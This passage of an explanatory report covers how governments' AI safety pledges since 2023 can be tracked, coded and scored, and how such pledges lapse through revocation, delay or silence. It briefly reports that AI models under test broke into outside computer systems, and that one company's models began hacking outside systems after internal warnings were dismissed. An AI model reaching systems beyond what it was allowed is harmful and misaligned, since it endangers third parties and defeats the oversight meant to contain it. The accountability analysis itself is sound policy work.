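# Holding governments to their AI safety promises: monitoring, disclosure and the role of outside researchers

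## What governments have promised on AI safety, and what accountability means

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It was a niche concern for most of the 2010s, and governments said little about it, but since 2023 they have made many pledges. A pledge is a public statement by a government, minister or party that it will take a stated action or bring about a stated result. Governments have kept some of these pledges and have revoked, delayed or quietly dropped others, and outsiders often cannot tell from the public record what happened to a given pledge.

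Governments began making AI safety pledges in quick succession in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110, which gave instructions to US federal agencies, and the G7 group of large democracies issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Two days later the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. The US, the UK and the EU also made announcements about AI "safety institutes". All of this took about two weeks, as Research Professional News noted in *Researchers can help hold politicians to their words on AI safety*, which argues what its title says.

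Politicians described the risks of AI in grave terms but made vague promises about them. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, listed AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons as "existential threats", and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared the risks with those of nuclear weapons. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" and to support a network of scientific research, but the only future date they give is for another meeting, in 2024. Ten of the countries, the EU and a group of AI companies went a little further in a session on testing. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release, according to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). But governments promised only that they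 "will plan to" share test results where they can do so safely and appropriately, and it is hard to think what would count as breaking that promise.

The main events since then are these:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: 28 countries and the EU resolve to cooperate on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
- May 2024, Seoul: leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the second summit.
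- February 2025, Paris: France hosts the third summit and renames it the AI Action Summit.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the fourth, as the AI Impact Summit.
- June 2026, Washington: President Donald Trump signs executive order 14409, on government assessment of frontier models.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026, London: Prime Minister Andy Burnham announces a package of AI safety and cyber security measures.

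Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, described a turn in 2025 from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and the G7 leaders' statement that June focused on growth and prosperity. Their description fits 2025 well but late 2026 less well. By then, AI models under test had broken into outside computer systems, part of what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Heads of government were also making safety promises again.

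### Four kinds of promise

It helps to sort the promises by what a government has to do to keep them.

Some governments have promised to pass a law. The British government elected in July 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, which its predecessor had declined to do. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had not yet acted. In December 2026 ministers were putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Such a promise depends on the legislature as well as the government, so when it fails, people can usually dispute who was at fault.

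Other promises place duties on a government's own agencies. In executive order 14409, Trump told a small group of national security officials to build a benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A president can issue such an order without Congress, but the next president can also cancel it without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025.

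A third group of promises is to create or fund institutions, typically AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK launched the first in November 2023, with an initial milestone of having a testing process ready in time for the models due out in 2024. By early 2025 the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). During 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so it does not claim to license models the way a medicines regulator licenses drugs.

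The remaining promises are agreements with other states, such as Bletchley, or with companies, such as the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control it calls for ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults they identify. Although the companies are the ones who must act, the Accord belongs among the promises of governments because Trump obtained the signatures and presented the result as the US government's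 answer to the problem.

A single announcement can mix all four kinds. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham's government promised to pass a cyber security bill, ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, set up a Cabinet committee on AI, and said it would seek a "Manchester Compact" with the other G20 countries. A single verdict on the announcement would therefore mean very little, so each promise needs to be judged separately.

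### The parts of accountability

In speeches, "accountability" is mostly a term of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. To find out whether a government is accountable for a promise, one has to establish who must answer to whom, about what, and with what possible consequences.

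Burnham's promises do fairly well by this standard. He made them on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Burnham answers for himself and his departments, and the committee is the forum. Some of the conduct in question is quite specific, such as publishing a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The consequences are informal, such as an uncomfortable televised hearing, a critical report or some loss of standing among MPs, but Bovens counts these. He also insists that accountability concerns past conduct, so the 30 November session could do little to hold anyone to these promises. The committee can do that when it next questions Burnham, by asking what became of them.

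The Bletchley Declaration does much worse. Its twenty-nine signatories resolved jointly to cooperate, which creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a policy, an outsider cannot work out who contributed what or who should answer for a failure. The signatories also named no forum to answer to. Each government might answer to its own parliament, though presumably only for its own share of the joint effort, and no text defines the shares. For the White House Accord, the reports that Mascellino describes go to a committee of the company's own board, and neither Congress nor the public appears among the recipients.

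Publication supplies only the first part of accountability. Bovens describes three stages of giving an account: the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum judges. A ministry that posts a progress report on its website has provided some information, but nobody has yet had the chance to question the report, and the job of judging it belongs to no one in particular. Bovens therefore treats open government and freedom of information as preconditions of accountability, and does not count transparency as a form of it. He also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward. If a government chooses what to publish and when, even the first stage is incomplete.

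Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the last element, the consequence, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. This seems right for AI promises, where governments have provided a good deal of information at little risk to themselves. He does replace "sanctions" with the milder "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries get results without being able to punish anyone.

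Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum: political (voters, parliaments, the media), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers and disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups, charities and the wider public). Outside researchers who check a government's promises, the people Research Professional News wanted to enlist, mostly belong to the social kind. Bovens doubts that social forums provide full accountability, because they often have no power to judge or sanction. Researchers can still be useful in the way national audit offices are. Those offices usually cannot enforce their findings, but they expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. Similarly, a researcher who shows that an agency missed a deadline can give that finding to a parliament, a court or a newspaper. If no such body takes it up, the minister can ignore it.

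In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. Official texts on AI tend to use the word in the first sense. At Bletchley, the signatories encouraged AI developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about dangerous capabilities, but did not specify to whom.

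### Outputs, outcomes and binding force

An output is something a government produces, such as a report, a rule or an office, and an outcome is the change that the output was meant to bring about. The 2023 summit provides an example. A minister told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, to build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. The full report appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 33 countries. Anyone can confirm that this output exists, but its existence doesn't show whether governments now share an understanding of the risks, which was the intended outcome.

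Outputs are much easier to check than outcomes, so everyone, including monitors, is tempted to look only at outputs. But a government can deliver every output it promised without achieving the outcome it wanted. An outcome can also happen for reasons unrelated to the government. If no one uses AI to build a biological weapon in the next five years, a safety institute may deserve some of the credit or none. Spending is even further removed from outcomes. Burnham's office announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without indicating how much would go to each. Even a full account of the spending would not show what the tests found or whether anyone was safer.

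Promises also differ in whether anyone can enforce them. A binding promise rests on a law or order that gives one party a duty and another the power to enforce it. Biden's order 14110 required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used in training. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk". Trump's order 14409, by contrast, binds government agencies but lets companies choose whether to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

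Trump told reporters that the White House Accord was "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary. So are many of the international initiatives that Scholefield and her co-authors reviewed, and others rest on principles too broad to enforce. Binding promises can also lapse, as Biden's reporting duty did when his executive order ended, and voluntary ones are still useful because critics can quote them. But a regulator or court may be able to act when a binding promise is broken, while the only penalty for breaking a voluntary one is whatever embarrassment other people can create.

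### Why AI promises are hard to check

Voters and legislators have trouble checking any large government programme, and AI adds further obstacles, of which the first is its technical content. A legislator can count the hospitals a government promised to build, but to judge whether it is testing AI models properly, they have to form a view of evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Specialists themselves regard evaluations as an immature science, so a government may truthfully say it tested a model and still tell a parliament little. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe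 in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Under order 14409, the benchmark is classified and the public has no definition of a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside party with technical expertise can catch errors. It proposes bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the government as independent assessors, and publishing the criteria by which companies qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to models. There is a decent case for some of the secrecy, since a published test of hacking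 ability would presumably help hackers, but it means outsiders must take a lot on trust. When the administration finished the framework under the order in August 2026, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* attributed the news to an official.

Rapid AI progress also makes it harder to hold governments to their promises. In June 2025 Shamir and Khullar cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the length of task an AI agent can handle was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would double roughly four times in the 29 months between the British election of July 2024 and December 2026, making tasks sixteen times as long. METR's more recent estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months. A promise to regulate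 "the most powerful models" therefore refers to quite different models when a party makes it and when parliament votes on it, and a government can always say, with some justification, that circumstances have changed.

Finally, companies hold most of the evidence. The public learned that AI models had reached outside systems during tests because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed it. But it took a newspaper investigation, described by Basu, to reveal that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A legislature that relied on what companies chose to publish would have known about the incidents but not the warnings. Heads of government are better placed, though perhaps less than one might expect. Two days before he addressed the Liaison Committee, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed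 them on what they were seeing in their own research. The AI Security Institute also briefed him on the risks, and he asked it to publish its letter. The committee members questioning him had to rely largely on what he, the institute and the companies had chosen to make public.

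## How to turn an announcement into a claim that can be checked

An MP who wants to check in a year whether Andy Burnham kept his promises on AI has to decide now what would count as keeping them. Political scientists have worked on the same problem with election manifestos since the 1960s, and researchers at the University of Toronto have done so with summit declarations since 1996. Both groups turn a political text into a list of claims and then look for evidence on each one. The method works equally well for a press release about AI.

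### From a sentence to a test

A researcher first copies out each sentence in which the government commits itself to something. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, count a statement as a pledge only if it promises one particular thing that "can be clearly determined to have occurred or not". Soft wording such as "we support" is acceptable if the party backs the action unequivocally. The firmer "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" doesn't count, because no evidence could settle whether the government had kept the promise.

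One sentence may contain several promises, so coders need a fixed rule for splitting it. The Toronto researchers use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which normally splits a sentence in two at the word "and". When G7 leaders promised in 2018 to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI, the researchers counted three commitments, which Kirton (2025) lists separately in *G7 AI Governance*. This is defensible, since a government could do one without the others, but it makes the number of commitments depend partly on officials' drafting style.

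For each promise, the coder then fills in four fields: who will act, what they will do, by when, and what public evidence would show that they did it. If the government named no actor or no date, the coder leaves that field empty, because filling it with a guess at what the minister meant would leave the researcher checking a promise the government didn't make.

The coder next has to write a test for "done", before looking at what happened. Otherwise the result will tend to depend on whether the coder is sympathetic or hostile to the government. Even a vague promise can have a specific test. In 2024 the G7 leaders promised efforts to make AI promote inclusion and equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave full marks to a government that took at least four "strong actions", such as setting up retraining programmes or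 funding research on how AI will change work. A government that took one to three strong actions, or several weak ones such as attending meetings, got partial marks. The threshold of four is largely arbitrary, but readers can see it and dispute it.

Two people should then code the same material independently. Thomson and colleagues tested both steps of their method this way. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99, and on average any two of them had both marked 74% of these. Seven researchers then judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, and the average pair agreed 93% of the time. The researchers therefore found it harder to agree on what a party had promised than on whether it had delivered.

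The 93% agreement rate somewhat overstates the method's reliability. For each pledge, one country specialist had collected the evidence and passed it to the others, so the exercise did not test whether two people searching separately would find the same things. With AI promises, most errors will probably occur in the search, because governments classify some of the evidence and companies hold much of the rest. Agreement is also high whenever most answers are the same. Two coders who each marked 90% of promises as kept, at random, would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

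When the coders disagree, they should publish both verdicts with their reasons, along with the verdict they settle on. Disagreement often means the promise was ambiguous, and readers should know that.

Monitors also need a rule for promises on which they find no evidence. The Toronto analysts list the sources they searched and give the government the lowest score, as if it had refused to act. This puts the burden of proof on the government, which is reasonable for a promise to publish something. It works badly for AI safety, where an agency may have built a classified test without leaving a public trace. The status "not publicly verifiable" is better in such cases because it leaves open whether the government acted. A Stanford team that tracked American executive orders on AI distinguished between actions it could not verify and actions the government had not taken.

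### How often parties keep their election pledges

Thomson and colleagues collected 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that entered government fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least partly (5,044 of 8,547). The version that Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) published a year later covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns. *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a book by Naurin, Royed and Thomson on a similar range of countries, also found that governments act on a majority of pledges in most places, most of the time. Yet Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that MPs try to keep their election promises.

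Fulfilment rates vary widely between countries. British governing parties at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges, and Swedish parties governing alone without a majority fulfilled 87%, while the lowest rates were in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy. The main predictor is whether a party governs alone. The odds of fulfilment (the chance that a party fulfils a pledge divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 66% lower in majority coalitions than in single-party majority governments, and 72% lower in minority coalitions. Single-party governments without a parliamentary majority did no worse than those with one. Within coalitions, the odds were 85% higher if the party that made the pledge held the premiership, and they were also higher if a coalition partner had made a similar pledge. Control of the relevant ministry made no significant difference.

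The British government elected in 2024 has a single-party majority, like all five British governments in the study, so judging by those governments, its promise to regulate frontier AI started with good prospects. The 86% figure is only a rough guide, because it includes partly kept pledges. An international agreement is more like a coalition pledge, because several governments have to consent and no prime minister has authority over the other governments.

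Some of the pledges were also easy to keep. Governing parties fulfilled 89% of their 755 promises to leave things as they were. Counting only promises of change lowers the overall fulfilment rate from 59% to 56%.

### What the G7's 92% on AI can support

The G7 Research Group, the Toronto team that follows the G7, publishes the longest-running scores for international promises. Its volunteers give each member, including the EU, a score for each commitment they assess: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for action against the commitment. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage:

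percentage = 50 × (mean score + 1)

If seven members earn +1 and one earns 0, the mean is 0.875 and the commitment scores 94%. If all eight start work but finish none of it, the mean is 0 and the commitment still scores 50%. The percentage is therefore not the share of promises kept, and it can't be compared with the election figures.

Kirton, who directs the group, reports average compliance of 92% on AI commitments, compared with 78% for all subjects over the G7's whole history. He concludes that what leaders promise at summits "their governments then do back home". The 92% is the average of four commitments, which scored 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%. Other reports by the group cover three more commitments.

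| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a "human centric approach" to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the "Hiroshima AI process" for discussing generative AI | 100% |
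| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes to help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The 2024 score comes from Rudolph and MacKellar, and the two 2025 scores come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. The table leaves out the 2024 and 2025 commitments to close digital divides, which Kirton lists under AI although they do not mention AI. The 2025 commitment scored 94%. The average over all seven commitments is 91%, so the headline figure is correct. But it supports a much weaker conclusion than Kirton's and provides hardly any evidence about AI safety.

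None of the seven commitments is about testing frontier models. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI promises the G7 made at Charlevoix dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 Kananaskis statement on AI did. A high score for 2025 therefore mostly means that governments encouraged people to use AI, as they had promised.

The seven are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Kirton's table has 127 AI commitments, but 22 of the 70 it counts for 2025 are on quantum technology. Scott, in *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the 2026 summit, says AI accounted for just over two-thirds of that year's 70. Without the quantum commitments, the total is 105, and the great majority have no score. The unscored ones include a 2024 promise of closer coordination between the members' AI institutes and a 2025 promise to publicise the OECD's reporting framework for AI companies.

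The group can't score every commitment. It assessed 20 of the 653 that the Hiroshima summit produced on all subjects, and Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts another 182 from June 2026. Under the coding manual, researchers choose mainly by importance and breadth, but they may also consider whether reliable information is available and whether members can comply within a year. These criteria are sensible for volunteers with limited time, but they favour promises that are easy to check or quick to keep.

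Vague wording pushes the scores up. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), from the sister group that follows the G20, assessed a 2023 promise to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". It gave all 20 members full marks, including China, Russia and the US, so the scores can't show which governments tried to keep the promise. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed by consensus, for which any UN member could claim credit.

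The general rules are generous too. Publicly reaffirming a commitment counts as the mildest form of compliance, and nobody has to show that the summit caused a government's action. A government that had done everything before the summit normally gets full marks as long as it does not reverse course. These rules make sense for checking whether governments act consistently with their declarations, but not for finding out whether the declarations changed anything.

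Even the comparison with 78% is less impressive than it looks, because recent summits have mostly scored well on everything. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) gives averages for all assessed commitments of 79% for 2019, 90% for 2021 and 96% for 2023, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give 92% for 2024 and 80% for 2025. AI beat its own summit's average by only four points in 2021 and 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025. The one large lead, of 21 points in 2019, was for a promise to keep exploring. The lead disappears in a slightly wider category, as Scott gives an average of 74% for 22 assessed commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum.

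The Hiroshima AI process, which scored 100%, is not among the 20 commitments in Hazra and Bisagni's report. The score presumably comes from a separate assessment, but Kirton does not give the test or the evidence behind it. This leaves a modest finding that, on a handful of mild promises about AI, most G7 governments did something relevant within about a year.

### The British statement of 30 November 2026

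When a coder fills in the fields, the main promises in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office come out like this.

| Promise | Who acts | Deadline | What would count as done | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a letter on the growing risks of AI | AI Security Institute | 30 November | The letter itself, public and dated | Due |
| Publish a National Cyber Action Plan | The government | 9 December | The full plan, public that day | Not yet due |
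| Publish details of new international standards | AI Security Institute | Before the Miami G20 summit in mid-December | A document that sets out at least one proposed standard | Not yet due |
| Create a Cabinet committee on AI | The prime minister | None | An official list with the committee, its chair and its members | No date to miss |
| Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government, with parliament | None | The bill becomes law | No date to miss |
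| Agree a "Manchester Compact" | G20 members | None, but Britain presides in 2027 | A text that all members adopt | No date to miss |

By 5 December, only the letter was due. The statement is good evidence that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, but not that the institute did so. A coder should mark the promise as kept only after seeing the letter and checking its date.

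The cyber plan is the easiest to judge because it has a specific publication date and anyone can check whether the document is out. The government also said that the plan would be "a generational upgrade to the country's cyber defences". That is an outcome with no measure attached, and it needs a separate entry so that publishing the plan on time isn't counted as achieving it.

For the standards, coders have to decide in advance how much detail counts as "details". A press release announcing that standards are coming should fail. The deadline also matters more than it does for the cyber plan. Little would change if the cyber plan came out a week late, but the institute is publishing its standards for other governments to discuss in Miami, and they can't do that if the standards appear after the meeting.

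Two coders might well disagree about the Cabinet committee. Burnham "announced the creation" of it, which could mean a finished act or a promise. An official list would show whether the committee exists. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether it does anything, because Cabinet committees normally keep their papers confidential.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported Burnham's plan for a global agreement in September, before the statement. By the end of November the agreement had a name but still no date, and Burnham described it as something Britain had "the aim of agreeing". Read literally, that promise only requires Britain to try to reach an agreement. It is better split into two claims, one about the G20's agenda and one about the agreement. Britain controls whether AI goes to the top of the agenda, and anyone can check this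 when the agendas appear. Whether there is an agreement depends on the other members. A coder may take the end of Britain's presidency as the deadline but should label it as an inference, because the government has not stated that deadline.

The test for the compact also has to be written before the negotiations get far. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage whose title refers to a "coalition of the willing", describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. If the US or China stays out, ministers may be tempted to sign something with a friendlier group and call that the Manchester Compact. One could set the grades now, giving full marks if all G20 members adopt a text that covers the four "guardrails" in the statement, partial marks if only some members do or if the text leaves some guardrails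 out, and a fail if there is no text by the end of 2027. Business Quarter reported that ministers have put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, so without a date for the compact, the promised law has no date either.

The four guardrails are not verifiable commitments. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The second is that governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers share their knowledge and are "quick to report incidents". The third is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and the fourth is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The guardrails mention developers and experts, but they don't require anyone in particular to do anything by a set date, and they include no measure of success.

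The second could easily be made checkable. The same statement describes a rule in the cyber security bill requiring organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the compact replaced "quick" with a set number of hours for AI developers, and named the body that receives the reports, an outsider could test it. A researcher can propose such a version and ask ministers to accept it, but should not score the government against it until they do.

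### Easy promises and ambitious ones

The government's promise to table an amendment to the cyber security bill is at the other extreme from the compact. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. A coder will have to mark the promise as kept once the amendment is tabled, even if the rules never apply to any department.

Critics of strict coding can fairly object that it would encourage any government that took the scores seriously to promise less. Suppose that Burnham talks to Sam Altman of OpenAI, as he said he would "in the coming days", and publishes the cyber plan on time, but fails to get any compact. On the Toronto scale he scores +1, +1 and −1, which comes to 67%. A prime minister who had promised only the phone call and the plan would have scored 100%.

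The evidence on whether ambition lowers scores is mixed. The election data suggest that it does, since parties kept 89% of their promises to change nothing and 56% of their promises to change something. The G7 data for 2025 show the opposite pattern. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) classifies commitments by their verbs, counting "adopt" and "build" as ambitious but not "continue" and "reaffirm". It reports interim compliance of 78% with the ambitious commitments and 35% with the rest.

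The 35% is misleading, however, because the arithmetic in the coding manual shows that the researchers had already halved the scores of the unambitious commitments as a penalty. Without the penalty the figure is about 70%, which fits the summit's overall interim score of 75%. The remaining gap is small, but other results show a gap in the same direction. Commitments from the 1996 summit scored 78% if ambitious and 60% if not, and an article on energy in *G7 France* gives 86% and 81%.

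A commitment's verb is a poor guide to its ambition, though. "Promote" counts as ambitious, but a government can promote something by holding a conference. The 2025 commitment to promote investment in quantum technology scored 100% for compliance. The G7 figures may therefore show only that leaders can easily comply with commitments that use ambitious-sounding verbs, so they are weak evidence against the objection.

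A better reply is to score ambition separately. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, a study of promises on debt and trade, Juricevic (2000) gave each commitment a mark out of five for how far-reaching it was, based partly on whether it would change the status quo. Kirton's adjustment instead combines ambition and compliance in one score, which turns the 75% for 2025 into 61%. Readers then can't tell whether a summit scored 61% because its leaders promised little or delivered little.

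If ambition and compliance were scored separately, the amendment would score low on ambition and probably high on compliance, while the compact would score high on ambition regardless of its outcome. Readers could then decide how much credit a failed attempt deserves. Coders should score ambition on the day of the announcement, because a promise tends to look more ambitious after it fails, especially to the people who made it.

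## How promised AI safety measures lapse

A coder who finds that a government has not kept a promise still has to record what happened to it. Promises lapse in four ways. A government can revoke a promise by formally cancelling it, delay it by moving or missing the date, or weaken it by requiring less while keeping it in name. It can also fall silent, doing nothing and never announcing that it has stopped trying.

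The four ways a measure can lapse leave different evidence. Anyone can look up a revocation, which has a date and usually a signature. To establish silence, a researcher has to search, find nothing, and decide when to stop looking. Cases also tend to combine two or more of the four.

### Revocation: Biden's executive order

Section 4.2 was the most demanding part of executive order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require ongoing reports from companies training models above the order's computing threshold. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. Companies had to share the test results before releasing the model to the public, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order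 on addressing AI risks* (2025). Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and CPO Magazine notes that he cited AI's potential risks to national security.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used this power to compel developers to report. That September the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. Because the government did not publish what companies sent in, outsiders can show that the duty to report ended but not how much information the government lost as a result.

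Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. The revocation was public enough to notice without a tracker. That same evening, Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the safety and transparency requirements for developers had stopped immediately.

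Trump repealed Biden's order on the grounds that it held back innovation, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. SC Magazine UK's *Trump Revokes AI Safety Executive Order* notes that the Republican Party had vowed to repeal it. Three days later, Trump signed order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Neither of Trump's orders cites evidence that the reporting duty had slowed any company down. That seems unlikely, since the duty applied to a handful of very large firms and asked mostly for results they would have had anyway. Critics had a better argument about the legal basis, because Congress had never voted for an AI reporting regime and Biden had stretched a defence production law to create one.

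Rescinding an executive order ends the continuing duties it created but can't undo finished work. By January 2025 agencies had completed many of the one-off tasks in Biden's order, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to managing the risks of generative AI. Order 14179 required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with the new policy. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI with its own, which kept the post of chief AI officer and some minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. Agencies' public inventories of their AI systems were better protected than any of these, because Congress had required them in a 2022 law, which a president can't cancel.

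The reporting duty had no such protection. As of December 2026, its nearest federal replacement is the voluntary early access under Trump's order 14409, which followed the revocation by about 17 months. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach again if Congress keeps renewing the Act.

### Silence and delay: Britain's AI bill

No British minister has formally withdrawn the promise to regulate frontier AI, which was quite specific at first. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data with it. Companies would also have to tell the government if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

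Labour's election manifesto that June left out the detail and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King read out the new government's programme to Parliament on 17 July, less than two weeks after Labour took office and five months after the detailed promise. It committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", so a law was no longer certain. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names a bill in brackets after promises such as the one on employment rights, but not after the one on AI. Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's content in the speech or the background notes.

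The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, welcomed what it took to be a commitment to legislate within the current Parliament, and asked for a bill "as soon as is practicable". But the government had given no date for legislation, so it could delay without missing a deadline.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the US. Kyle, by then technology secretary, spoke of needing "a bit of sense of humility" with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". That position could justify waiting indefinitely, since there will always be a newer model to test.

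The parliamentary session lasted almost two years, so the next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. It announced 37 bills, none of them on AI safety. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, called the AI bill "conspicuously absent" and compared the 2024 promises with the new programme. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that the speech instead offered AI companies a temporary relaxation of existing rules so that they could try out new products.

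Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. He abolished the science and technology department, whose ministers had been responsible for the promise, and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. The cabinet seat raised the status of AI, but the changes also meant that the prime minister, department and minister who had made the promise in 2024 were no longer responsible for it.

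That autumn ministers gave a series of answers that are hard to fit together:

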